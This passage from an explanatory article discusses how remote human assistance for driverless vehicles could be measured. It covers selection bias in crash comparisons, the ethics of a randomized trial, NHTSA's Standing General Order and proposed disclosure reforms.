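In several of his questions, the senator asked for the data a test requires: the frequency of requests for remote assistance, the time from request to response and action, and every crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. The companies already collect much of this. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day and logs every interaction. Tesla logs all remote actions, and May Mobility keeps a database of its agents' interactions.

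| Data | What they would help to estimate | What the companies have disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests by situation and mile | When the vehicle asks | No rates in 2026 |
| Time from request to answer | The price of help | Waymo gives an average of "a matter of seconds" |
| Advice used, rejected or too late | How often help changes the plan | Waymo resolves the "vast majority" before an answer |
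| Outcomes with and without help | The value of a human check | Crash reports, with no separate field for remote assistance |
| Driverless miles by place | The crash rate | Waymo only |

Even with all these data, comparing collision rates with and without human help would mislead, because vehicles request help in harder situations. In the earlier failure-predictor example, easy passes have a collision risk of 1 in 100,000 and hard ones 91 in 100,000. If the vehicle requests help only on hard passes, and people prevent nine in ten collisions, passes with help have a risk of 9.1 in 100,000 and passes without it 1 in 100,000. Human help then appears to make passing about nine times as dangerous, although it prevents most of the collisions on hard passes.

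An experiment could remove this bias by randomly assigning which vehicles ask for approval in similar situations. At the original risks of passing the truck, 100,000 passes with approval would produce about one collision, and 100,000 without approval would produce about ten. A fleet that meets 4,000 trucks a week would need 50 weeks to complete the trial. The trial would cause about nine collisions that asking would have prevented, so no responsible operator should run it on a public road.

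A company can learn a good deal without taking that risk. When Waymo's software resolves a question before the agent replies, the agent could still finish the answer. The company could measure how often the two disagree in each kind of situation and have a second person review those cases. The disagreements would identify the manoeuvres where letting the software go ahead alone needs closer study, though they wouldn't prove that the software was wrong, as the school bus incident in Austin showed. The company could then replay each recorded scene in simulation, once with the software's decision and once with the agent's.

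### What the rules require companies to disclose

The main federal source is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. An amendment in force since June 2025 sets property-damage thresholds for reporting that are closer to those for police reports. This makes comparisons with human drivers easier, but it also removes from the public record many minor contacts that could have helped reveal dangerous situations before a serious crash.

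The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, and it does not distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep their crash descriptions confidential. Waymo and Zoox told the senator that they do not ask for this, and Zoox added that it would state in its reports whether remote staff had played a role.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey says there are no federal standards for remote assistance and wants policymakers to set safety benchmarks before the companies expand further. California does regulate the training of remote staff, and Zoox must meet reporting conditions attached to a federal exemption for its vehicles. In 2025, Waymo had the testing company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance programme against an industry code of practice. TÜV SÜD examined training and procedures and confirmed that the staff were not driving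 remotely, but Waymo's account of the audit includes no request rates or outcomes.

Teoh and colleagues propose several changes to the federal order. Companies would report their mileage every month, by location and by whether a person was supervising. In each crash report, they would state who or what was driving immediately before impact, distinguish remote driving from remote assistance, and use the same injury scale as police databases. With these changes, researchers could calculate crash rates for every company without reading hundreds of descriptions.

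The proposals would still leave out requests that ended safely, which are nearly all of them. To estimate the effect of these requests, a regulator would need totals for each type of situation: how often vehicles asked, how long they waited, what they did and what happened next. The companies' trade secrets objection to publishing this information has some force, since competitors could learn from a detailed log where a vehicle struggles. But a regulator could collect the logs in confidence and publish only combined figures, and Aurora offered to brief the senator or his staff in a way that protects its proprietary information. In the EU, a fully automated vehicle must already record each request and each remote instruction, so the data for these figures should exist from the first day of service.
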